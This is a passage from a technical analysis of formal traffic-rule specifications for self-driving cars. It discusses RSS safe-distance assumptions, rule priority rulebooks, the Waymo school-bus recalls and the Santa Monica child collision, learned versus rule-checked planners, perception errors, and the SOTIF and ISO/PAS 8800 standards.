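The standard does not fix the values. According to an overview by IEEE (2022), they should cover "reasonably foreseeable" behavior, meaning what is technically possible and occurs at a credible or measurable rate. IEEE found only two such assumptions in existing regulations, one of them a German provision that lets a car assume vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². With the other figures from the RSS example, this limit gives a gap of 66 meters.

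The research that IEEE reviewed gives developers a wide range of pedestrian speeds to choose from. One laboratory study measured average speeds of 1.5 meters per second for walking and 2.5 at the peak of a jog. Another source gives a maximum of 4.6 for jaywalkers at an intersection, and the highest figure for running is 12.4, about the top speed of the fastest sprinters. If a developer assumed 12.4 everywhere, the car could hardly drive past a sidewalk.

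A later recommended practice from IEEE (2024) gives guidance on choosing and validating the values. According to the IEEE working group's description, IEEE 2846 does not cover errors in perception and prediction, and it does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. A company can therefore comply with IEEE 2846 and still choose a poor value. Whoever judges the car needs to see the values and the evidence for them, such as how often vehicles on local roads brake harder than the assumed limit.

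### Objections to RSS

Critics worry that such a car would be too cautious. At 25 meters per second, a gap of 58 meters is 2.3 seconds, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that highway drivers commonly keep less than 1.5 seconds. At that speed, a lane of 5-meter cars would carry about 1,400 cars an hour with 58-meter gaps and about 2,600 with 30-meter gaps. Other drivers would also move into the longer gap, and the car would have to drop back each time.

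Mobileye replies in *Vision Zero* (2019) that RSS aims for agile driving, because overly defensive cars would block traffic. Maierhofer and colleagues add that automated cars can obey the rules and still keep up with traffic because they react faster than people. But the example already assumes a response time of half a second, and cutting it to zero would still leave a gap of 39 meters. Raising the guaranteed braking to 6 m/s² shortens the gap more, to 30 meters, but passengers would find such braking unpleasant and the driver behind would have to match it.

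The disagreement over values is partly about what other people should have to accept. According to *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which restates RSS in a logic of obligations and permissions, the line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts. Measuring how often drivers brake harder than 8 m/s² does not establish how often is too often. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff also object that RSS has no legal basis because its rules do not come from national law. The duty of care is a legal principle, but the formulas are Mobileye's interpretation of it, and a court could interpret it differently.

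RSS also makes blame the test of safety. Mobileye wrote in *Implementing the RSS Model* that a car using the model "will never cause an accident". Before RSS, Rizaldi and Althoff argued in *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles* that a car that provably obeys the traffic rules cannot be held responsible for a collision.

A car that is never to blame for a crash can still hit people. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a pedestrian waiting at a red light at a crosswalk while a car approaches on green. The car may drive at normal speed, on the assumption that the pedestrian will stay on the sidewalk. If the pedestrian steps out too late for the car to stop, the car is not responsible, but the crash would still count in an assessment of risk balance.

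The fifth rule in Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* applies even when someone else is at fault. When an object suddenly appears in the car's path, the car must veer into the next lane if it can do so without causing a different collision. This rule covers crashes that the car can still avoid at the last moment. It does less to prevent crashes that the car could have avoided only by slowing down before anything went wrong. Preventing those depends on the assumptions built into the car's software about people hidden from its sensors.

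### Ranking the rules

Veering out of the lane breaks one rule to keep another, so the planner needs a way to rank them. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a method they used on nuTonomy's self-driving cars. Each rule scores every possible outcome by how badly that outcome breaks the rule, and a rulebook puts the rules in order of priority.

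Suppose a ladder falls off a truck and the car has three possible paths. The scores are invented:

| Rule, highest priority first | Brake in the lane | Swerve slightly over the line | Move fully into the next lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions (impact speed) | 5 m/s | 0 | 0 |
| Stay in the lane (distance over the line) | 0 | 0.5 m | 2 m |
| Keep the ride comfortable (peak acceleration) | 7 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 3 m/s² |

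The first rule eliminates braking in the lane. The other two paths are equal on collisions, so the car applies the second rule and swerves slightly. The third path would be more comfortable, but comfort counts only when paths tie on every higher rule.

Temporal logic can supply the scores. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) explains that this logic can measure by how much a car keeps or breaks a rule. If the safe distance is 9 meters, a gap of 12 meters keeps the rule by 3 meters and a gap of 7 meters breaks it by 2.

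A rulebook does not have to rank every pair of rules. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) gives an example with six rules, in which two have equal priority and neither is ranked against a third. If unranked rules favor different paths, the rulebook alone does not determine which to take, and engineers have to add a ranking or a way to break the tie. Because some traffic laws conflict, engineers may prefer to leave such gaps until they have thought about a real case.

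Strict priority also has a drawback, because the smallest improvement on a higher rule outweighs any loss on a lower one. Suppose clearance from pedestrians ranks above making progress, and the clearance score gets worse with every centimeter below 10 meters. The car might then wait indefinitely behind a man chatting at the curb. Engineers can avoid this by giving any clearance above a threshold, such as 1.5 meters, a perfect score, but they then have to justify the threshold. Strict priority still has an advantage over a planner that adds up all its goals with hidden weights, because a reviewer can read the ranking and dispute it.

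### A child hidden by a stopped car

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating. According to its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car was driving north at 17 mph at about 8:30 a.m. Five vehicles were waiting at a stop sign in the oncoming lane. The girl got out of the last one, walked to its front and crossed quickly through the gap behind a Chevrolet Suburban. The car braked but hit her near its front-right headlight. She had minor injuries.

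Waymo said the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 before contact, according to Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Robotaxi Strikes Child Near Santa Monica Elementary School* (2026). If the car took half a second to respond, it traveled 3.8 meters at 17 mph (7.6 meters per second) before braking. If it then braked at 7 m/s², a realistic rate on a dry road, it traveled another 3.6 meters while slowing to 6 mph. By this rough estimate, the girl came into view when the car was about 7.4 meters from the point of impact. A full stop from 17 mph would have taken 7.9 meters, including the response time, which is about half a meter more than the car had.

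From 15 mph, the car would have stopped in 6.6 meters, before reaching her. This holds for any response time and any steady rate of braking, because braking distance grows with the square of speed, and stopping from 15 mph takes less distance (15² = 225) than slowing from 17 to 6 mph (17² − 6² = 253). At 25 mph, the posted limit where the crash happened, the car would have hit her at about 22 mph.

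A 15 mph school zone ended about 40 feet (12 meters) before the crash site. On the figures above, the car left that zone about 5 meters before the girl appeared. Gentle acceleration of 1.3 m/s² would have taken it from 15 to 17 mph in that distance. The car may still have been over the limit moments before the crash, as Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* reported was probable, but the published facts don't establish it.

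The fourth rule of RSS applies here because the Suburban hid the girl. The rule requires a car to allow for road users it cannot see, unless their behavior would be unreasonable. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a child behind a parked car, and handle it by setting a maximum speed that the car must assume for a hidden pedestrian. The car's safe speed depends heavily on that maximum.

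Suppose the car passes the line of vehicles with 1.5 meters to spare, and a child steps into view from behind one of them. Moving at speed *u*, the child reaches the car's path after *T* = 1.5/*u* seconds. If the car is very close when the child appears, its front passes before the child reaches its path. If it is far enough away, it can stop. To avoid a dangerous range between these distances, the car must be able to stop within the distance it would otherwise cover in *T* seconds. Its speed can therefore be at most 2*b*(*T* − *ρ*), where *ρ* is its response time and *b* is its braking deceleration.

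If the child walks at 1.5 meters per second, *T* is one second and the car may drive at up to 7 meters per second, or 16 mph. If the child jogs at 2.5 meters per second, the limit falls to 3 mph. At 3 meters per second or more, no speed is low enough, because the child reaches the car's path before the brakes respond. Even at the permitted speeds, a child could run into the side of the car.

The reconstruction suggests that the girl was jogging. She covered roughly 3 meters, the space beside the car and most of its width, in about 1.2 seconds, or 2.5 meters per second. A rule written for walking children would have allowed 16 mph, nearly the car's speed before it braked. If the rule assumed jogging children, the car would have had to drive at 3 mph along the whole line of vehicles, which few drivers behind it would tolerate. Driving half a meter farther from the line, where the street is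 wide enough, would raise that limit to 9 mph, as would cutting the response time from 0.5 to 0.3 seconds.

A developer could also assume faster children only near schools and at certain hours, but would have to decide what counts as a warning that a child might run out. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened the regulator's own investigation, the girl ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB, citing video, describes a line of traffic at a stop sign. A car that expected children only around parked vehicles might not slow down for a line like that one.

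Police said early information indicated the girl had crossed outside a crosswalk and away from the crossing guard on duty, according to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*. Under RSS, the car might not be responsible if she was moving faster than the maximum speed assumed for hidden pedestrians. NHTSA is instead asking whether the car used appropriate caution, given the nearby school, the drop-off hour and the children in the area.

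## Where following the rules goes wrong

Few traffic rules are as clear as the one for school buses. Under section 545.066 of the Texas Transportation Code, drivers must stop for a school bus with its signals on and wait until the bus moves off, the bus driver waves them past or the signals go off. Yet Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses in Austin and Atlanta in the fall of 2025, and some did so again after the company changed the software to prevent it.

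### How a courtesy overrode a duty

Waymo designed its ADS to avoid blocking "priority vehicles" such as public buses and school buses. The company explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) how this courtesy conflicted with the duty to stay stopped.

The features had been in earlier versions of the software without causing the problem. On August 20, 2025, Waymo released a version that changed how the automated driving system predicts what other road users intend to do, and by mid-September much of the fleet was running it. With the new predictions, the system sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to get out of the way while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

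This can happen even if nobody changes the planner. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the planner moves the car whenever the estimated chance that the car is blocking a priority vehicle exceeds 50 percent. For a school bus loading children, the old prediction software puts that chance at 10 percent and the new version puts it at 60. The planner still passes every test that uses the old predictions. The new prediction software may score better than the old one across all traffic, because school buses are such a small part of it. To find the fault, engineers have to test the planner and the new prediction software together with a loading bus, and keep the test going after the car has stopped.

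If the rulebook had ranked staying stopped for the bus above making room for it, no estimate that the car was blocking others could have made it move. Waymo's remedy made a similar change, and its cars no longer put keeping out of others' way above staying stopped for the bus. Waymo also listed misplaced priority among the causes of the June 2026 freeway recall.

The first event Waymo attributes to the defect happened on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued before the stop arm had retracted. On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car left a side street to the right of a stopped bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car first stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to students getting off, and continued down the other side past the stop arm. The two accounts may describe the same event, although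 the car stops only in NHTSA's.

In October, Waymo's engineers found the cause while analyzing a rise in how often its cars passed buses. On October 30, a company committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release. Every affected car had it by November 17, eight weeks after the first event. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the defect, the last on November 14, and said no collisions had resulted. In December, it recalled 3,067 vehicles.

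In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Carnegie Mellon safety specialist Philip Koopman gave two possible explanations for the violations. If the cars had been passing buses all along, Waymo had either not known or not acted. If the behavior was new, validation had missed it, and the safe miles driven on earlier software had not predicted it. The recall report supports the second explanation for this defect. Waymo's ADS had passed 100 million miles in July 2025, a month before the release, so none of those miles tested the combination that failed.

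When NHTSA opened its investigation in October 2025, it thought similar incidents had probably happened before, because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

### After the fix

The Austin school district wrote to Waymo about 19 violations and asked it to stop driving during school pickup and drop-off times. On November 24, a week after the fix reached the last car, an NHTSA official asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving at those times or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo declined to suspend service and said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

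*US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that one of the Austin district's 19 cases involved a car that stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Waymo had linked only 12 citations to the software defect across all its cities, so at least seven of the Austin cases are missing from that count, either because they drew no citation or because Waymo attributed them to something else.

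On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car committed the same violation for a different reason. A remote assistance agent had given the wrong answer to the car's prompt. The NTSB recorded clear weather and daylight. Four of the five human drivers who passed the bus did so while the Waymo car was still stopped.

If the agent answers that prompt by wrongly saying that the signals are active, the car waits a little longer than it needs to, but if the agent wrongly says that they are not, the car may drive past children who are crossing. A company could make the second mistake less likely by requiring two agents to agree that the signals are off before a car passes a bus. If each agent is wrong once in 100 times, independently of the other, both are wrong once in 10,000 times. The real gain would be smaller, because a poor camera image can mislead both of them.

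The agent also needed to know which state's law applied. The street in Austin has two through lanes in each direction and a left-turn lane, with no median. Texas requires oncoming drivers to stop for a stopped school bus on such a road. Section 22454 of California's Vehicle Code exempts them on any road with at least two lanes in each direction, so a car meeting the bus on a similar street in San Francisco could lawfully have kept going. Six weeks before the Austin stop, NHTSA had asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) whether its approach to school buses varied by location, whether it complied with each applicable law, and what criteria allowed the ADS or remote assistance to send a car past a stopped bus.

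Two days after the January 12 stop, the Austin district reported another incident, involving a bus on a special-needs route. The NTSB is investigating both, along with similar cases in the city. Koopman expected its final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would put it in 2027 at the earliest.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the school bus incidents the agency had identified happened after November 17, 2025, when Waymo finished installing a software fix. NHTSA will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, but it had not announced any findings by late November. The total number of incidents is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

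Without that total, it is hard to tell how much the fix helped. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the fix was complete, and almost a year passed between the fix and the query. Suppose there were 16 incidents in the first two months and 24 in the nine school months that followed. Then 60 percent came after the fix, even though the rate fell from eight a month to fewer than three. NHTSA found that the cars kept passing buses, so the fix did not remove every cause, but it may still have corrected the defect Waymo had found.

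Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, but a citation requires a record of the violation. Koopman points out that Austin's buses carry enforcement cameras, while the reports from Atlanta depended on people who happened to see a car pass. The period since March also includes the summer vacation. Evidence from Austin's cameras alone, during school terms, would be more informative.

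Koopman roughly estimated that Waymo's record on school buses was perhaps ten times worse than human drivers'. Waymo considered how often people pass buses illegally before it decided on the recall. A fair comparison between Waymo and human drivers requires knowing how many stopped buses Waymo's cars encountered, a figure NHTSA requested from the company in December 2025.

A reader of Koopman's article objected that a weakness in a few rare situations may be acceptable if driverless cars prevent many deaths overall. That argument is weaker because Waymo could have addressed the weakness and kept the fleet's other safety benefits. Koopman noted that the company could have put safety drivers on board or used the bus locations published by tracking apps to keep the cars away from buses, though either step would have cost money or reduced service. He also suggested a points system, like the one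 for human licenses, that would take cars off the road or restrict their ODD after repeated dangerous violations.

### When an officer overrides the signs

A police officer standing in an intersection can hold traffic at a green light or wave it through a red one. Drivers have to obey the officer, so a car that follows every sign and signal may still break the law.

On November 19, 2026, along with the recall over closed freeway lanes, Waymo filed another, also covering 4,488 vehicles. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car had followed an officer's directions before something temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo had finished updating the cars on November 6.

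As with the school buses, the cars could recognize that they had to stop but did not always stay stopped. Temporal logic can show how easily an engineer could make this mistake. These two rules are illustrations and do not come from Waymo's software:

| Rule | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G( officer signals stop ⇒ stopped ) | The car must be stopped at every moment when it detects the signal |
| G( officer signals stop ⇒ (stopped U released) ) | Once it detects the signal, the car must stay stopped until something releases it |

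The new symbol, U, means "until". Suppose an officer raises a hand and the car stops, and then a passing truck hides the officer for four seconds. Under the first rule, the duty ends as soon as the car loses sight of the hand, so the car may go if the traffic light is green, while under the second rule it has to wait.

The second rule is also difficult because someone has to define "released". A wave from the officer clearly counts, but the officer may drive away without waving, and then the autonomous car would wait forever. An engineer could let the duty lapse after the officer has been out of sight for a set time. Four seconds would be too short for the truck, and a full minute would infuriate the drivers behind. The law gives no figure because it relies on drivers to see what has happened.

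The car also has to decide whom to obey. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, Hogan asks what a car should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't a police officer. He also imagines officers diverting traffic onto a highway where the robotaxi is not allowed to drive. Since California's order of November 11, any driverless Waymo car in the state could face that situation. It would have to disobey the officer, disobey the regulator that licensed it, or stop and block the diversion.

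Hogan argues that driving is partly social, since people wave each other ahead and improvise an order when traffic lights fail. When he first saw a California police car weaving across the lanes with its lights on, he did not know this was called a traffic break, but he slowed down and stayed behind it. A developer cannot write a rule for every such situation in advance, though a general rule, such as never passing a police car that is doing this, would cover many of them.

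### Gaps in the law itself

School buses and police officers at least come with definite legal duties. Other traffic laws leave much more for the driver to settle.

Some traffic laws use words that a computer can't evaluate. California's basic speed law forbids driving faster than is "reasonable or prudent" for the weather, visibility, traffic and road. A court would have to decide whether 17 mph was reasonable for the Waymo car that struck a girl in Santa Monica. Developers replace the law's words with a formula, and testers can check whether the car obeys that formula but not whether a judge would accept it.

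Many traffic rules have exceptions that everyone knows but some traffic codes never mention. Suppose a delivery truck has stopped in the only lane, next to a solid center line. Human drivers wait for a gap in oncoming traffic and go around it. Some codes expressly allow drivers to cross the line to pass an obstruction, while elsewhere drivers rely on police and judges not to penalize them for it. An autonomous car that never crosses a solid line waits behind the truck until the delivery is finished.

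If engineers let a driverless car cross into the oncoming lane to pass an obstruction, they have to define an obstruction. "A vehicle that has not moved for 20 seconds" would include a stopped truck, but also the last car in a line waiting at a red light. The driverless car would then pass the whole line on the wrong side of the road. Requiring hazard lights would exclude the line of cars, along with any truck whose driver forgot to switch them on.

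Duties can also conflict. Germany's traffic code, the StVO, requires drivers to clear a path at once for an ambulance with its siren and blue lights on, but also to wait at a red light. A driver at the front of the line can often make room only by creeping over the stop line, and German practice accepts this if the driver takes care. A rulebook that ranked the ambulance above the red light would permit the creeping, but it would also permit driving straight across the intersection. The engineer needs to add a rule that the car may go only as far as necessary to make room.

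Finally, local custom may differ from the law. Many drivers roll slowly through a stop sign when nobody is around. Tesla programmed this habit into a test version of its driver assistance software, which could pass an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph if it detected no one nearby. In early 2022, after meeting with NHTSA, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars to remove the feature. But on a freeway where most people exceed the limit by 10 mph, a car that keeps to the limit forces a steady stream of traffic to change lanes to pass it.

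In such cases a company has to decide whether its cars will follow the law or the custom. Deliberately breaking the law is hard to defend to a regulator, even where the custom is harmless. But a car that follows the law strictly can annoy or surprise other drivers, who then bear some of the resulting risk.

### Writing more rules

A company that discovers a gap can add a rule. Waymo did this in its remedy for recall 25E084, which settled which of two duties comes first. Such a change is easy to explain and test, since a tester can put a car in front of a loading bus and see whether the car stays there.

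The results since then have been mixed. NHTSA's query shows that correcting one priority did not end the school bus incidents. A person made the error on January 12, and no ranking of priorities inside the car could have corrected it. The hand-signal update reached every car only on November 6, 2026, so it is too early to judge its effect.

Rules become harder to verify as they accumulate, because each may interact with the others. Fifty rules form 1,225 pairs, and 60 form 1,770. Most pairs never matter, but someone has to find out which ones do. An old rule can also start to produce the wrong behavior when a different part of the software changes, as the priority-vehicle features show. For every software release, a company therefore has to retest even the rules nobody has edited, using the new predictions.

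### Learning to drive from data

Another response, called end-to-end learning, is to train a single neural network on recordings of driving so that it converts sensor data directly into a path for the car. Engineers don't have to define an obstruction or decide how far the car should creep for an ambulance if the recordings contain enough examples of people handling these situations well. The network can also learn customs that aren't written into law, such as how large a gap drivers in a particular city expect when someone merges.

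Koopman doubts that an end-to-end system can learn from recordings how to handle rare situations with special rules. A stop sign on a post means stop, look and go. One on the side of a school bus means stay stopped until it folds away, and one held by a crossing guard means something different again. Recordings contain many ordinary stop signs but few of the others. He says school bus failures are what he would expect from an end-to-end system, but he does not claim that this type of system caused the failures at Waymo. The recall report gives a more specific explanation, and the fault it describes could also occur in a system with handwritten priorities.

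Recordings also contain people's mistakes. A network trained to imitate the human drivers around the Austin bus on January 12 would have received five examples of illegal driving from a single stop. Developers can remove such examples or penalize violations during training, but they need a written rule to recognize a violation.

The largest test on public roads is Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver assistance product built around an end-to-end network. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million Tesla cars after 58 reports of traffic violations with the software in use, including driving through red lights and entering oncoming lanes. Some drivers reported that their car had stopped at a red light and then set off before it changed, much as Waymo's cars had done at school buses. These reports can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody has published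 how many red lights the cars handled correctly, and human drivers were supposed to correct the errors.

In an end-to-end system, no line of code tells the car to stay stopped for a bus, so a reviewer has to rely on tests of how the car behaves around many buses, in different light and traffic. If the car fails, engineers can add examples and retrain the network, but this may change how the car behaves in other situations, so they must also repeat tests that don't involve buses.

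### Learned driving with a rule-based check

A third design combines the two. The network proposes a path, and a separate program checks it against a short list of formal rules before the car follows it. If the car is waiting for a school bus and the network proposes a path past the bus at 5 mph, the checker rejects it because the bus's stop arm is out. The network may propose another path, and if every proposal fails, the car stays where it is. In December 2025 Waymo described a related design, in which learned models generate the car's path and produce signals for validating it.

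The network can then be as complicated as its makers like, because the checker is small enough for people to read and perhaps for a theorem prover to analyze. The RSS formulas suit this role well, since a program can calculate the minimum distance for any proposed path.

However, Waymo's experience in 2025 and 2026 suggests that a validation step doesn't guarantee that a car will obey the special rules. Its published filings on the school buses don't show whether the step lacked a check of paths against the bus rule or had one that didn't work. On January 12, a check that relied on the same facts as the planner wouldn't have helped, because the agent had answered that the signals were not active, and even a perfectly written rule about active signals would then have let the car through.

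A checker may also reject good paths. If a car generates ten paths a second, it generates 36,000 in an hour, so a checker that wrongly rejects one in 100,000 would interfere about once every three hours of driving. Most of these errors would pass unnoticed, because the next path arrives a tenth of a second later. But if the software keeps making the same mistake, such as taking a parked bus with a folded stop arm for a loading one, the car could stand in the road until someone intervenes. Engineers can loosen the rule to prevent this, but the checker would then let more bad paths through.

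Rejecting a path is useful only if the car has something safer to do. In front of a school bus, it can wait. A car that has stopped on a railroad crossing or in the way of an ambulance has to move, and the checker can't plan a path for it. The company must therefore also verify a backup planner and show that the car can switch to it in time.

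## Checking that the car perceives what the rules refer to

Terms in the formal rules, such as "ahead", "same lane" and "officer signals stop", depend on the list of objects that perception produces, so even a well-written rule fails if an entry is wrong. Anyone evaluating the car therefore has to find out how often the list is wrong and which mistakes could hurt someone.

### How each sensor fails

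A camera records light, so it does badly in darkness, fog and low sun, or with mud on the lens. It also doesn't measure distance. Software can calculate distance by comparing the views of two cameras set apart, or a neural network can infer it from how the scene looks. Leaf Jiang, whose start-up develops the two-camera method, says inference is more error-prone. In IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving*, Jiang gives the example of telling an adult at 50 meters from a child at 25 meters.

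An object's height in the image depends on its real height divided by its distance, so a man 1.8 meters tall at 50 meters looks as tall as a toddler 0.9 meters tall at 25 meters. A car traveling at 30 mph needs a deceleration of 1.8 m/s² to stop within 50 meters and 3.6 m/s² to stop within 25. The two figures become easier to tell apart as the car approaches, because the nearer one grows faster in the image, but by then the car has less distance left in which to stop.

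Lidar times the return of its own laser pulses, so it works in the dark and measures distance very accurately. It can't tell a red light from a green one, and its points spread out with distance. If neighboring beams are 0.2 degrees apart, they are about 10 centimeters apart at 30 meters, and lidar could miss a chain 2 centimeters thick hanging between them. Dense fog also reduces lidar's performance at long range, though radar may still track the vehicles ahead, according to Future Transport News' *Waymo autonomous vehicles still depend on seeing the world clearly*.

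Radar measures speed directly, from the change in frequency of the returning wave. But it measures only motion toward or away from the car, and a pedestrian crossing straight ahead has almost none. It is also poor at separating objects that are close together. At 100 meters, one degree of angle covers 1.7 meters, about half a lane. Signs, bridges and manhole covers return echoes too, and software that ignores stationary objects to avoid false alarms may also ignore a stopped car.

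Because these sensors have different weaknesses, Waymo combines them. Waymo (2024) described its sixth-generation system as having 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars, which together cover up to 500 meters around the car. Waymo (2026) announced the start of driverless operation with this system in February.

### How a wrong entry becomes a wrong move

Most perception errors that matter to the planner fall into five groups:

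| Error | Example | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Missed object | A man in dark clothes is absent from the list | The car does not brake for him |
| False object | Steam from a manhole appears as a solid obstacle | The car brakes hard and the driver behind may hit it |
| Wrong class | A woman pushing a bicycle appears as a vehicle | The car expects her to move along the lane, not across it |
| Wrong position or speed | The car ahead appears faster than it is | The car follows too closely |
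| Lost track | A cyclist passes behind a van and reappears as a new object | The car has no record of where she was heading |

Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested such errors by altering the information sent from perception to the car's control software. They ran 18,356 simulations of cars crossing an intersection without traffic lights and added errors in 9,661 of them. Missed vehicles, blind regions, phantom objects, delays and drift in the angle of objects all significantly raised the odds of a collision. Linear drift brought cars closer together but did not significantly raise those odds. The results may differ for pedestrians or on a freeway, since the team tested only one layout with crossing traffic.

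Even a small error in measured speed can make a correct formula produce an unsafe gap. In the earlier example of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), both cars traveled at 25 meters per second and the minimum gap was 58 meters. The formula subtracts the front car's braking distance, which was 25²/(2 × 8) = 39.1 meters. If perception puts the front car's speed at 27 meters per second, the formula instead subtracts 27²/(2 × 8) = 45.6 meters, and the planner accepts a gap of 51.7 meters, which is 6.5 meters too short. If the front car then brakes as hard as the model allows, and the rear car does only the minimum the model requires, the rear car hits it at about 7 meters per second (16 mph). A program that checks the gap using the same wrong speed will not detect a violation.

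If perception is never wrong by more than 2 meters per second, the planner can allow for the error by subtracting 2 from every measured speed before it applies the formula. With a measured speed of 25, this lengthens the gap to 64 meters. Halving the possible error to 1 meter per second would remove 3 of the extra 6 meters, so the engineer can calculate how much a better speed measurement would shorten the gap. It is hard to show that the error never exceeds the limit, including in spray or when the car ahead is an unusual shape.

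### Why average accuracy says little about safety

Developers commonly test perception on recorded images in which people have marked every pedestrian and vehicle, then average the results over all the images. Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC*, examined 1,000 images from a public driving dataset and found that only two showed night or low light and three showed glare. A detector that missed every pedestrian in those five images would still have almost the same average score.

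Hüger, of Volkswagen's software company Cariad, proposes choosing test images by risk. Engineers list dangerous conditions, such as people partly hidden by vehicles. They weight each condition by how bad a miss would be, how often the condition occurs, how hard detection is, and how easily a good average result could make them overconfident. They then examine the images with the highest total weight. In a test with a small off-the-shelf detector, 98.5 percent of 200 images chosen this way contained a missed pedestrian in a risky condition, compared with 34 percent of 200 images chosen at random.

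The comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage. A missed pedestrian counted only if the image met one of the listed conditions, as about 37 percent of all images did. Random selection was therefore unlikely to score much above 37 percent, however bad the detector was. The detector was also very weak, missing more than 85 percent of the marked pedestrians in every sample. A more useful result is that the risk-based sample still contained only two night images, because the dataset had no more. Finding out how a detector performs at night would require recording more night images.

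### From a hazard to a requirement

Safety engineers can work in the other direction, starting with a way the car could hurt someone and calculating how good perception must be to prevent it. In the earlier example, a pedestrian steps onto a crosswalk in front of a car traveling at 30 mph (13.4 meters per second). The figures are illustrative.

1. Braking at 4 m/s² takes 13.4²/(2 × 4) = 22.4 meters.
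2. The planner and brakes need 0.3 seconds to respond, which adds 4.0 meters.
3. The car should stop 4 meters short of the crosswalk.
4. If perception has half a second to list the pedestrian, the car travels another 6.7 meters.

The total is 37 meters. The perception system must therefore detect, within half a second, anyone who steps out at that distance, and locate them accurately enough to tell whether they are on the crosswalk or the sidewalk. The distance grows if the car drives faster or the road is wet.

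The engineer also needs a limit on how often perception may miss this deadline. Suppose a car meets such a pedestrian once every 100 miles, and the company will accept one collision from this cause in 100 million miles, or one in a million encounters. If nine out of ten late detections end without contact, because the pedestrian stops or the car brakes harder, perception can be late at most once in 100,000 encounters.

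An average score can't show whether a detector meets this requirement. At ten images a second, the deadline allows five images. A detector that misses pedestrians in 10 percent of images would miss all five only once in 100,000 encounters if its misses were independent, but they rarely are. A man in a dark coat in front of a dark wall, for example, is hard to detect in all five images. If one pedestrian in 1,000 is undetectable throughout and the detector finds everyone else in every image, it scores 99.9 percent but still fails 100 times as often as the requirement allows. Testers have to count the encounters in which the detector failed, separately for night, rain, children, wheelchair users and any other group or condition that might be difficult.

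### Standards for systems that work as designed

A detector can overlook a man in a dark coat even when all its parts are working. ISO 26262, the carmakers' long-standing safety standard, deals with malfunctions such as a severed wire or a failed processor. Weaknesses like the detector's fall under ISO 21448 (2022), which covers what engineers call safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF.

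The standard separates a weakness in the system from the circumstances that expose it. For example, a detector's trouble with half-hidden people is a "functional insufficiency", and a row of parked vans outside a school is a "triggering condition". Together they can lead to a crash. Developers look for such pairs through analysis and testing. When they find one, they can improve the function or restrict its use, for instance by lowering the car's speed beside parked vans.

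ISO 21448 also sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers can test the known hazardous scenarios directly. They need broader searches to find the unknown ones, such as long drives on varied roads and randomized simulations, and they must keep monitoring the fleet after release. They try to shrink both groups until the residual risk is acceptable. Developers must set and justify the numerical limits for acceptable risk themselves, because the standard does not specify them.

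Machine learning makes this harder because the detector learns to recognize pedestrians from examples instead of written rules, so the car can fail to detect what the examples leave out. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts the two older standards to artificial intelligence in road vehicles. (A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard.) Developers who follow it derive safety requirements for the learned component and its data, check the data against them, test the trained model, and monitor it in use. A team that had required 5,000 marked pedestrians at night would have rejected Hüger's image pool before calculating any accuracy, but it couldn't have learned from the specification whether 5,000 was enough.

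### Redundancy and shared causes

A second kind of sensor should catch much of what the first misses. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss one object in 10,000. If their misses are independent, both will miss one object in 100 million (10,000 × 10,000).

Now suppose 1 percent of each sensor's misses have a cause that makes both sensors miss the same object. Then the pair misses about one object in a million, 100 times as many as before. Better sensors may not help much. If engineers cut each sensor's other misses tenfold but leave the shared cause alone, the pair still misses about one in a million.

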